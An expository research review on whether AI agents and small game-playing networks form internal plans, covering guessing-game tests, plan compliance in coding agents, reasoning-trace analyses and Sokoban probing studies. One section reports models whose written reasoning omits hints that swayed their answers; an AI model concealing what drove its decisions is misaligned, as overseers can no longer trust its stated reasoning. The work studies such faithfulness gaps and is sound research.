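Guessing games test a simple version of keeping a private plan, in which a model has to keep one item secret over several turns. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discussed the game of 20 questions, where the model is asked to think of an object. If the player gives up, the model names its object, and the player can then regenerate that reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, so it can't have chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a hidden monologue recording the object would easily fix this.

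Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a test with numbers. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and then asked "Is it 1?" in one set of conversations, "Is it 2?" in another, and so on. If the model has already settled on a number X and answers honestly, it says yes to i only when X is i. Therefore

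Σᵢ P(yes to i) = Σᵢ P(X = i) = 1

whichever numbers the model prefers. They asked each question 200 times. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave these results:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers out of 200 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 217 |

The probabilities therefore add up to 217/200 = 1.085.

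Eleven of the 17 models had sums below 0.05. They answered no to almost every number, so they can't have been accurately reporting a number they had chosen. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models answer no because any single guess is probably wrong.

GPT-4o's sum of close to 1 doesn't show that it had chosen a number, because a model that said yes to each number with a probability of 0.1 would also have a sum of 1. A sum far from 1 does rule out that the model had chosen a number and was answering honestly. GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 with only three numbers to choose from, and 0.08 with 20.

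These conversations are identical up to the question, so any number the model picked before then must be the same in all of them, not 7 in some and 6 in others.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two models with and without a secret choice written in the context. The models saw ten options, were told to choose one secretly and replied only "DONE". When later asked to name their choice, they gave answers spread across the ten options. When the context stated the choice, they assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. Other researchers had seen models change their answers during such games and concluded that the hidden choice was drifting. In Shkolnikov's experiment, this apparent drift almost disappeared once the context contained a choice.

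Baldelli and colleagues found much the same in Hangman. After four turns, they copied the game. In one copy they asked the model for its word, and in each of the others they asked it to confirm or deny one of five words that fitted the game so far. To pass, a model had to confirm only the word it had revealed. The four models passed 2% to 12% of the time without their earlier private reasoning, and 76% to 100% with a private note that they had to rewrite every turn.

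Copying the game is necessary because consistent answers within one game don't show a commitment. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that a host can play the number game Bulls-and-Cows without a secret. For each guess, the host picks a random number that fits its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number and then forgets it. Every possible game is exactly as likely as it would be if the host had chosen a random number at the start. This is a small instance of the equivalence behind Kuhn's theorem.

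A model can choose a secret object and still reason badly about it, so contradictions aren't a reliable test of whether it has chosen one either. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, it avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When they reminded it of the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, that rose only to 27.5%.

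These results fit the theoretical limit on transformers. An exploring agent can't keep a randomly chosen plan from one turn to the next unless something records the choice, but it could work out the same plan again at every turn.

### Blocked routes, changed goals and resampling

In each of the following tests, the researcher pauses a run and saves its full history, including any private reasoning and the state of the files. The researcher then restarts many copies, because runs vary so much that comparing a single pair shows little. With 50 restarts in each condition, a rise in some action from 20% to 60% would be about four and a half standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce.

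**Blocked route.** Blocking the agent's next step reveals little about whether it has a plan, because an agent following a routine can also react to an obstacle. It is better to block a later step and tell the agent before it makes the first choice that depends on that step. For example, if two corridors lead to an exit and the agent normally takes the shorter one on the left, the experimenter can block the left corridor partway along and tell the agent before it chooses a corridor.

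1. Pause the run before the agent chooses a corridor.
2. In half of the restarts, tell it that the door at the far end of the left corridor is locked. In the other half, tell it about a locked door that is on neither route.
3. Record only its first turn.

A planning agent should go right immediately, while an agent that reacts to obstacles as it meets them should walk left to the locked door and then turn back. A fixed routine of avoiding any corridor mentioned in a warning would also send the agent right. Researchers can detect this routine by adding cases in which the locked door lies beyond the exit, so that going left is still best. Changes that leave the maze equally difficult, such as those in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), can rule out a simple preference for right turns.

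**Changed goal.** This is the test most like outcome devaluation.

1. Pause the coding agent when it has found a test file but not opened it.
2. In half of the restarts, have the user write that they no longer want a fix and only need the faulty file's name. In the other half, have the user repeat the original request.
3. Record the next action, and ask separate copies what the goal now is.

The last step matters because an agent may mix the two goals. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, found that agents sometimes did this when stating their goal after researchers had switched it. An agent still partly trying to fix the bug has a reason to read the test, so reading it wouldn't show a habit.

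An agent that chooses a sensible next step for the current request would also pass this test. A harder version would keep the goal but limit the agent to two more actions, one of which must be the edit. An agent that represents the later edit should then use its other action to get the information it most needs for that edit. An agent following a routine could pass only if it had learned what to do when few actions remain.

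**Resampling.** This test changes nothing at first. It looks for the point at which an outcome becomes settled.

1. Choose a bug that either of two files could plausibly contain.
2. Restart the run many times from the beginning, after the directory listing, after the search, and so on.
3. At each point, record how often the agent goes on to edit each file.

Suppose the agent edits the parser in 50% of restarts from the beginning, 52% after the listing and 94% after a search that returned both files. The search results didn't favour the parser, so something else in the history, possibly the search term, raised the rate. To test this, the researcher could replace the term with a neutral one that returns the same results and resample. If the rate falls back to about 50%, the original term caused the increase. It would still be unclear whether the model used the term to form a plan to edit the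 parser or the term itself cued each later step.

The explanations predict the following results:

| Explanation | Later step blocked | Goal changed | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal plan | First turn changes | Skips the test | Can settle before the evidence favours one file |
| Learned routine | First turn stays the same | Reads the test | Settles as cues appear |
| Environment | Changes if only one route still works | Skips the test if reading it is no longer useful | Settles when the evidence favours one file |
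| Instructions and harness | Keeps any turn they prescribe | Reads the test if they require it | Settled from the start if they fix the choice |
| Own transcript | Repeats earlier turns | Repeats earlier kinds of action | Settles as a pattern builds up |
| Low randomness | No prediction | No prediction | Settled from the start, but not at a higher temperature |

A reactive routine could match the top row in any single case, since it needs only a learned response to that case. This explanation becomes less plausible as the number of cases grows. Four goals, five possible blocks and ten layouts give 200 combinations, and an agent that usually chose the right first step in each would need either many separate habits or some general way of working out what comes later. The researcher would still have to make sure that the training data didn't cover similar combinations, which is difficult when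 developers don't publish it.

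## What agents' written plans and reasoning show

Many agents write a plan or some reasoning before they act, and this text might settle whether they have an internal plan when their actions alone don't. Suppose the coding agent starts by writing out its usual four steps. This written plan might guide what the agent does next, but the agent might also ignore it or might have taken the same steps without it.

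Comparing an agent's written plan with the trace of its actions shows whether the agent ignored the plan. To find out whether the plan guided the actions or only described them, a researcher has to change the plan. If the researcher replaces "read the test" with "read the change log", an agent that relies on the plan should open the change log, while one that doesn't should still open the test.

Even if a written plan guided an agent's every step, it would not show that the agent also had an internal plan, because the text could come from a habit of writing plans of a certain kind.

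### Plans in the instructions

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents by changing the plan in their instructions. They collected 16,991 traces from SWE-agent with four models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan tells the agent to navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. One version had no plan, and the other six left out reproduction, left out validation, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a closing summary, moved reproduction after the patch, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

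SWE-agent does nothing to enforce the plan, so Liu and colleagues measured compliance with three scores:

- Coverage, C, is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the trace.
- Order, O, is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity, F, is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trace together. It falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

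Overall compliance is (C × O × F)^(1/3). An agent that reads some code, edits it and stops has C = 0.5, O = 0.5 and F = 1, so it scores 0.63 despite skipping half the plan.

Under the standard plan, on the bugs it fixed, Devstral covered nearly every phase in order, scoring 0.99 for both coverage and order. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.79 for coverage, and GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored a little lower.

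In the runs with no plan, the instructions only asked the agent to make the changes that the bug report required. Most Devstral runs still navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order, with some extra steps in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence, often without reproduction, and the two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. The standard plan therefore largely described what Devstral would have done anyway. The DeepSeek models followed the plan less closely when they had it, but their behavior changed more without it. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and the drop was much larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for Devstral or GPT-5 mini.

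Changing individual phases gave similar results. When the plan put reproduction after the patch, Devstral still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as instructed, but it also did that with no plan. The plan more clearly guided GPT-5 mini, which consistently ran the project's existing tests first when the plan began with them. Devstral, given the same plan, still started by reading code.

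A plan can also lead an agent to fail. Among bugs with repeatable results under the standard plan, Liu and colleagues found between 4 and 16 per model that the model fixed only when it had no plan. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep patching the code to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly from memory.

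Liu and colleagues conclude that agents without a plan fall back on workflows they learned in training. All four models used the same harness, so the differences in their default order of steps must come from the models. A learned routine is the simplest explanation, but a stable internal plan would also fit. Devstral's consistent practice of reproducing the problem first could also be either a habit or a judgement that reproduction helps.

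GPT-5 mini was more flexible. It often skipped reproducing easier bugs, where the bug report probably gave enough information to find the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. An agent that reproduced bugs in order to locate them would behave this way, but a detailed report could also trigger a different habit.

The finding that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan calls for some caution. DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs when the plan left out reproduction, and in 413 runs when the plan only added a summary at the end. A closing summary gives an agent no reason to work differently at the start, so these failures probably reflect sensitivity to the wording of the instructions.

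Agents also complied about 13% less on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that models are less likely to have seen in training. This would be consistent with agents following a routine tied to familiar tasks, but the bugs' difficulty could also explain the drop, and the comparison used only 31 bugs.

### Plans that agents declare

An agent might follow a plan more closely if it wrote the plan itself. Oota and colleagues, who found the low rates of plan-following described earlier, ran three models on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and coding (SWE-bench Verified). They compared three conditions. In the first, the agent acted step by step with no declared plan. In the second, it chose a type of plan and wrote one, which stayed in its prompt while it acted step by step. In the third, it chose a type of plan and separate software enforced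 that type.

The four types were a fixed list of steps, a list revised after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, and a search that carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best result. Oota and colleagues also forced every task through each type in turn, to find the best single type for each benchmark. The results for DeepSeek-V4 were:

| Benchmark | Followed its unenforced plan in order | Success with no plan | Success with unenforced plan | Success with chosen type enforced | Success with best single type enforced |
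|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 44% | 48% | 72% | 92% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 6% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 38% | 36% | 42% | 44% |
| WebArena | 68% | 46% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

On WebArena, the agent followed its written plan in about two thirds of runs but succeeded almost no more often than it did without one. The plan may therefore have mostly described what the agent would have done anyway. Checking this would require measuring how often runs without a plan match the same plans by chance or habit.

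Agents followed longer plans less often, partly because longer plans have more steps at which an agent can deviate. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 followed 37% of its plans with four or five steps. If it carried out each step with the same independent probability, that probability would be about 80%, and it would follow about 23% of plans with six or seven steps. It actually followed 21%. Gemma-4 fell from 50% to 5%, whereas the same calculation predicts a fall to 36%. Something else was disrupting its longer plans, perhaps the difficulty of the tasks that called for them.

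These percentages are rough. A program counted a plan as followed if every step it could check appeared in order, with any number of other actions in between. Two people who judged 100 ALFWorld traces agreed on only 71%, and the program agreed with each of them about as well, after allowing for chance. Departing from a plan can also be sensible. For example, an agent that planned to look for a pillow and then fetch it has no reason to keep looking if it finds one immediately.

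Enforcing the plan helped much more, but the 92% on ALFWorld comes from the search type, which makes three or four complete attempts and has a judge choose among them. Three step-by-step runs with the same judge closed only part of the gap. Because software dictates the order of steps, these results can't show that the agent itself plans.

The agents' choices of plan type are more informative. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks 5,000 times, which kept the model's overall preferences but broke any link between task and plan type. The real choices were not better than the shuffled ones by a statistically reliable margin. The models evidently favoured certain types of plan without reliably fitting them to the task, so even declaring a plan can be partly a habit.

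### Search trees in written reasoning

Written reasoning can contain lookahead as well as a list of steps. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models use the lookahead they write. The models played four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board, where a piece can go in any empty cell. This game is probably much rarer in training data than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory.

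The full reasoning of 14 models was available, covering 9,696 turns. GPT-5 converted each piece of reasoning into a tree. The first level holds the moves the playing model considered, the second holds the opponent's replies it mentioned, and so on. A human annotator did the same by hand for 140 turns. The two trees were identical in 75% of cases, and most of the others differed slightly. Their maximum depths matched in 98.6% of cases.

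On average, the models' deepest lines of play ran 1.0 to 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier work estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, but it inferred this from the moves they played, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Models that considered more first moves won more often. After Chen and colleagues controlled for this, models that looked further ahead did no better.

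To find out which parts of a tree affected the choice, they fitted several formulas to the models' moves. Each formula uses a score h for a board, based on features such as how many unblocked threes each player has. The myopic formula scores a move by the board it immediately produces and ignores the rest of the tree. The full-tree formula starts from the ends of the written lines and works back, assuming that each side picks its best option. A third formula mixes the two. For a board s where the opponent moves next, it is

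V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min V(s′)

where s′ ranges over the boards after the replies in the tree, and γ is the weight on lookahead. When the model moves next, the maximum replaces the minimum. In each case, the probability of a move is proportional to e^V.

Suppose move A gives a board worth 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to 1. Move B gives a board worth 3, and the best reply reduces it to 2. A scores higher under the myopic formula, and B scores higher under the full-tree formula. Under the mixed formula, A scores higher as long as γ is below 2/3.

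The myopic formula predicted moves better than the full-tree formula for all 13 models with enough data. Only the myopic formula was right in 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree formula was right in 512. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general set of board features, γ was zero for ten models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so lookahead may have had some influence on their moves.

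The written trees are also incomplete. The full-tree formula may compare a move that the model explored three steps ahead with one it explored only one step ahead, so the formula could predict poorly even if the model did use its lookahead.

Chen and colleagues then deleted paragraphs from the finished reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. The ranges below cover the three models.

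| Text removed | Changed move |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0–2% |
| Final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32–60% |
| Final decision and all discussion of the most-explored rejected move | 0–1% |
| As in the second row, but with paragraphs that mention only first moves restored | 3–5% |
| As in the row above, with deeper paragraphs also restored | 2–4% |

Deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changes the agent's choice, so the reasoning clearly affects the move. Restoring the shallow paragraphs removes nearly all of that effect, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper lookahead hardly matters.

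That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The model may have reached a verdict, such as "this cell looks strong", by writing out the opponent's replies, and that verdict can remain in a paragraph edited to mention only the first move. A better test would delete the lookahead before the model writes its verdict, then let it continue.

The study also measures only written lookahead. The score h counts the opponent's threats, so a model that blocks a winning line can look myopic even if it anticipated the win internally. The results are therefore evidence against treating a long written search as the process that chose the move, but they don't establish how far ahead the model looks without writing.

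### Stated exploration and actual proposals

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' statements that they were exploring with the experiments they proposed. Five models chose batches of experiments over ten rounds, with results drawn from seven existing datasets on proteins, chemical reactions and materials. For a chemical reaction, for example, the model picked a ligand, base, solvent, temperature and concentration, then saw the yield. Its prompt listed every combination it had tried and the result of each.

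The reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of traces. GPT-5-mini scored each piece of reasoning from 0 to 1 for how much it aimed to explore, and Akke and colleagues compared this with three measures of the proposals:

- Novelty is the share of components that differ from the closest combination already tried. Changing only the temperature in a five-part recipe scores 0.2.
- Rarity is higher for options that the model has seldom picked before.
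- Coverage gain is the share of all available options that the batch tries for the first time.

The study measured novelty, rarity and coverage gain against random choice and adjusted for the round, because every proposal is new at the start. When the models worked without tools, their stated intent had no detectable correlation with novelty or rarity and only a weak one with coverage gain. The models' proposals stayed closer to earlier ones than those of every statistical method in the comparison except one, which deliberately changes one component of the best result so far.

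When the models' reasoning proposed exploring particular options, the next batch included at least one of those options 94% of the time, so the models were not simply writing one thing and doing another. But a model can do what it wrote and still propose something close to recipes it has already tried. For example, it can write that it will try a new ligand, then try it while keeping the other four components from its best recipe. Akke and colleagues therefore describe a gap between intention and ability. A sentence telling the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty did not significantly change novelty, rarity or coverage, which fits that description.

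They also tested the effect of including the list of past experiments in the prompt, but only with agents that had a statistical tool. The tool learned from all the results and suggested candidates, and the agent chose the final batch. Access to the tool made stated intent correlate positively with all three measures. Removing the list strengthened the correlations and moved the proposals further from earlier ones.

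In the main version of this test, the agents also could no longer filter the tool's suggestions. A follow-up with two models separated this change from the removal of the history, which accounted for most of the effect. Performance did not clearly improve.

The history therefore seems to have kept the proposals close to what the agents had already tried, as an agent's own transcript can. This may not be the whole explanation, because an agent that can't see past results has to rely more on the tool, which can be set to favour uncertain candidates. Still, someone reading only the reasoning would have expected the agents to explore much more broadly than they did.

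### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning can also omit things that affect a decision. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model influenced by the hint acknowledges it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), reasoning models from several families often failed to do so. They acknowledged hints less often in their final answers than in their private reasoning. They were also less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules.

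One reply is that text is harder to fake when the model needs it to do the task. A model that can't work out the right action without writing the intermediate steps should usually fail if it leaves them out. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) provides some support. Its agents decided whether to move a file that the history described as locked or unlocked. After its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 cases when it was unlocked and never when it was locked. When the researchers kept the locked history but inserted the reasoning from the unlocked version, the agent moved the file in 43 of the 114 cases.

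In a harder version, the history stated whether the file was locked and later reported one change. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the outdated status, moving the file in 17 cases where it was now locked and only 4 where it was now unlocked. With reasoning inserted, the action depended almost entirely on that text, and changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same made a difference in at most two cases. In this version, the model relied on the written reasoning for the file's current status, which it tracked poorly without it.

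An agent's written reasoning can influence its action even when the action doesn't follow from that reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), inserting a single suggested action into an agent's reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred. The same agents sometimes failed to act on facts they had stated correctly. In three examples, the agent reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it. So when an inserted plan changes an agent's behaviour, the agent could be responding to the plan as a suggestion rather than acting on the reasons it gives.

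The reply also applies only to what the model needs to write. To act correctly, an agent may have to write down whether a file is locked, but it can do so without revealing its reason for moving the file. A capable model may not need to write anything to follow a sequence as simple as list, search, read, edit. Whether it is following a plan when it does so depends on how far ahead it can plan without writing, which its text can't show.

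## Evidence from small networks trained in simple worlds

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how far ahead it plans without writing. Small neural networks that play games are a good place to start because they write nothing, so any plan they have must be in their hidden states. They are also small enough to inspect completely. One has about 1.3 million parameters, while language models have billions. That network behaved as if it were planning, though nobody had built planning into it, so researchers asked whether it had an internal plan before they asked the same about language-model agents.

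### Planning-like behaviour in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The DRC is model-free, meaning it has no separate component for simulating the results of its actions. The version that later researchers studied has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its hidden state over to the next move.

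Several things about the DRC's behaviour suggested planning. It beat MuZero, an agent with a built-in planning procedure, and it could solve puzzles with more boxes than it had seen in training. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, that making it stand still for six steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute before moving, raised its success rate by 4.7%.

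Bush and colleagues argued that these signs were not enough, because complex learned heuristics could produce the same behaviour. For example, extra time might help only because the network needs several passes to spread information across the board.

An early study of agents' hidden states did not establish whether those states contain plans. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained predictors to name a Sokoban agent's next five moves, with and without access to its internal computation. For MuZero, access to the agent's explicit plans raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. Access to hidden states helped only moderately for the DRC, which they classed as an implicit planner, and for IMPALA, which they classed as non-planning. They suggested that the hidden states might contain plans, or might just describe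 the board in a form that was easier for the predictor to learn from.

The comparison between the DRC and IMPALA was also less clear-cut than their labels suggest. Chung and colleagues trained their DRC for 25 million moves, a tenth as many as Bush and colleagues later used, so its internal plan may have been less developed. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a residual network, the same general type as IMPALA's.

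### Reading a plan from the board

Bush and colleagues used a three-step method. They probed for information that a planner would need, watched how the apparent plan formed, and then changed it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. For each square of the board, they trained probes to read two things:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square later in the game and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
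- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction it will next do so.

Each probe's output was up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depended on what the agent did later, so the researchers could label a position only after the game had ended.

The simplest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question. Each had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to work out a route itself. These probes still did far better than probes trained on the raw board. They did barely better when they could also read the neighbouring squares, which suggests that the network stores this information square by square. Every level has a different layout, so the probes could not have succeeded by learning one fixed sequence of moves.

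For the second step, Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes grew over successive passes through the network, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. The routes also changed between passes. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few passes later, they led the box along a longer route that kept the corridor open.

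The researchers then added a wall across a planned route after the agent's first step. Over the next few steps, the arrows formed a different route to the target. A stepwise policy could make the same moves, but here the route also changed in the hidden states. When the researchers removed a wall to open a better route, the plan changed in some levels but not others. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. If so, it doesn't re-evaluate all possible routes at every step.

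Most of these examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. They also took a broader measurement over 1,000 games, making the agent stand still for the first five steps. This gave the network 15 extra passes, and the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those passes.

### Changing the plan

For the third step, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some, the agent itself had to walk to another part of the board. In others, it had to push a box to a target. It normally took the short route. To change this, they edited the hidden state g at particular squares by adding the probe's weights w for a chosen answer:

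g′ = g + w

They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran each kind of intervention on 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight orientations) and compared it with adding random weights of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route changed | Same, random weights | Box's route changed | Same, random weights |
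|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes sent the agent the long way too, and their success rate varied widely from one set to another. The probes' weights worked much more often, though the advantage was smallest for boxes in the first layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes decoded a different route after the edit, so the edit seems to have changed the plan as well as the next move.

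The hidden state therefore represents the agent's future moves and influences what the agent does. This meets the earlier definition of an internal plan, which doesn't require the agent to evaluate its plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 positions from difficult levels, using a similar DRC. Their probe predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing the hidden state to send a box in a given direction worked 49.3% of the time on average, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of positions. The corresponding figures for the agent's own direction of movement were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

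Edits to a box's direction tended to fail when the push would have left the box stuck. The network may have been taking the consequences into account. But the researchers edited only one square at a time, so another possible explanation is that the rest of the hidden state still contained the old plan.

Part of the weakness came from the probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each of which stores one number per square, and found 59 that directly represent routes. In one, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will later move right. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next move 53.2% of the time, while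 interventions using the probe did so 20.7% of the time. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. An intervention can therefore fail because the probe was poor, even if the agent does use a plan.

The channels also showed how the plan forms. Learned weights extend a route from one square to the next. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

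It is less clear whether this counts as evaluating plans. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier found no sign that the network compares the values of whole plans, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in that sense. The later work found that the network abandons blocked routes and chooses between competing ones, but doesn't score them by length. It usually picks the shorter route because that route connects to the target first. The agent therefore only partly meets Bush and colleagues' stricter definition of planning, which requires evaluation.

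The DRC also sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. It can't be exploring, because the whole board is already visible. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable times in other games. Making it stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Most of the circling evidently gave the network time to compute, so it was a sign of planning, although the shape of the circles revealed nothing about the plan.

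Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form internal plans. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from the original paper, and they did better on probing than on interventions. The agents had no internet access but may have learned about the paper in training. Recall alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because simpler research systems built on the same models recovered less than 20%. Finding information in a network that predicts its moves seems easier than showing that the network uses that information, even when the network is known to plan.

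### Exploration loops in ForageWorld

The agents that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained are a closer match for the question of whether consistent exploration reveals a plan. Their simulated world, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 grid, and the agent sees only a 9-by-11 window of it. The agent has to find food and water, avoid predators and sleep. Food appears in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill. When the agent dies, it starts again in an arena with a new layout. Its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half, and it gets nothing extra for exploring.

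The agents nevertheless explored in a regular way. From the centre of each new arena, they made gradually wider loops out and back, each in a new direction, until they had covered most of it. They then moved mostly between food patches they had already found. This is across-instance consistency. The positions of food and obstacles can't explain it because they differed every time, but the starting point and the arena's size and orientation stayed the same.

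In 7,978 decisions to return to a patch, the agents favoured patches they had visited recently and those where they had seen more food, and avoided those where they had met more predators. These factors all concern the past, so an agent could make these choices from memory without representing its future route.

The case for "implicit planning" therefore depends mainly on the agents' hidden states. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from these states where the agent would be a given number of steps later. They used the first three quarters of each episode for training and the rest for testing. The probe did better than a baseline that used the agent's average movement, up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. The agents had no world model and were not trained to predict the future, so the researchers took this as evidence of emergent planning.

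But a probe could make such predictions even if the hidden state contained no plan. An agent that is far to the east and usually loops back to the centre will probably be further west in 50 steps, and a probe could predict that from the agent's present position alone. A stricter baseline would also use the agent's recent direction and the patches it had found. Only an improvement over that baseline would suggest that the hidden state contains a choice of route.

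Another of their results counts against the idea that this information produces the loops. In the main experiments, the researchers also trained the agent to report its position relative to its starting point. When they left out this extra training, the probe did no better than chance and performance fell in large arenas, but the agent's movement patterns barely changed. The regular movement evidently didn't depend on position information that a linear probe could read, though the agent may still have represented its route in another form.

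Ants searching for a lost nest and bees making their first flights from the hive also move in widening loops that gradually turn around a central point. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that "simple control policies" may converge on this kind of search when an animal or agent has to survive with limited information. One such policy would be to walk out, return to the start, turn a little and go slightly further next time. An agent following it would need to track the way back and its last direction and distance, but would not need to represent any later loop. Such a routine would produce much the same pattern in every new arena.

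In a later account of the work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that it is very difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is planning implicitly. They write that an agent heading for food could be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment or following a simple heuristic. Their account also describes the predictions of future position as highly accurate, whereas the paper mainly shows that they are better than chance.

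None of the experiments tested whether the predicted positions cause the agent's movements. Removing the agent's memory left it stuck in small loops and shortened its life, but that shows only that it needs memory. The third step of Bush and colleagues' method would test for causation. A researcher could edit the hidden state so that the probe predicts the agent will be to the east in 50 steps, leave the agent's estimate of its present position unchanged, and see whether it heads east.

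### Different training, different algorithms

Similar networks can solve navigation tasks in different ways depending on their training. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter transformer, on text describing walks around four-by-four grids. Each square had a random two-letter name, so the models could not memorise places.

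One model learned to continue random walks. A second received a walk that visited all 16 squares once and learned to write the shortest route between two of them. The researchers then trained a copy of the second model further on partial random walks instead of complete ones.

To find out how the models kept track of position, Baumgartner and colleagues erased the hidden states for all the earlier direction words (such as "NORTH") at different layers. When the random-walk model had to complete loops of 4 to 12 moves, it almost always failed if they erased the directions in the early layers, but always succeeded if they erased them at layer 8 or later. By then it had evidently combined the separate moves into a position on a map. A probe could also read the squares' coordinates from its hidden states. Both shortest-path models improved only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, which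 suggests that they kept using the individual directions.

The original shortest-path model was perfect on its usual task, but on a five-by-five grid it found only 3.6% of the straight routes from one edge to the opposite edge. The further-trained copy found 78% of them, with no detectable change in how it depended on the direction words. More flexible behaviour is therefore not enough evidence that an agent has switched from a routine to a plan.

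Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their training data, but the tasks also differed. The random-walk model predicted a next step, while the others wrote whole routes. The copy may also have kept the original model's method. Training a shortest-path model on random walks from the beginning would help separate these explanations.

The study is also more about maps than plans. The model with the clearest map was trained on random walks, which are not aimed at a destination, and the experiments did not test whether any model represented the later steps of a route before writing the first.

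### What carries over to language-model agents

The Sokoban results show that reinforcement learning can produce an internal plan in a network not designed to plan. The lack of a built-in planner therefore does not rule out internal plans in language-model agents. Bush and colleagues' three-step method can also be applied to these agents. For example, a grid-world study of the language model GPT-OSS-20B probed an agent's hidden states for its later actions.

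We can't learn from these networks how often language-model agents plan. The DRC practised one game for hundreds of millions of moves, and players who don't look ahead do badly at that game. A coding agent can often recover from a bad step by undoing an edit or running another search. It has also learned from a great deal of text about how people fix software, so it has many more ready-made routines to use. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

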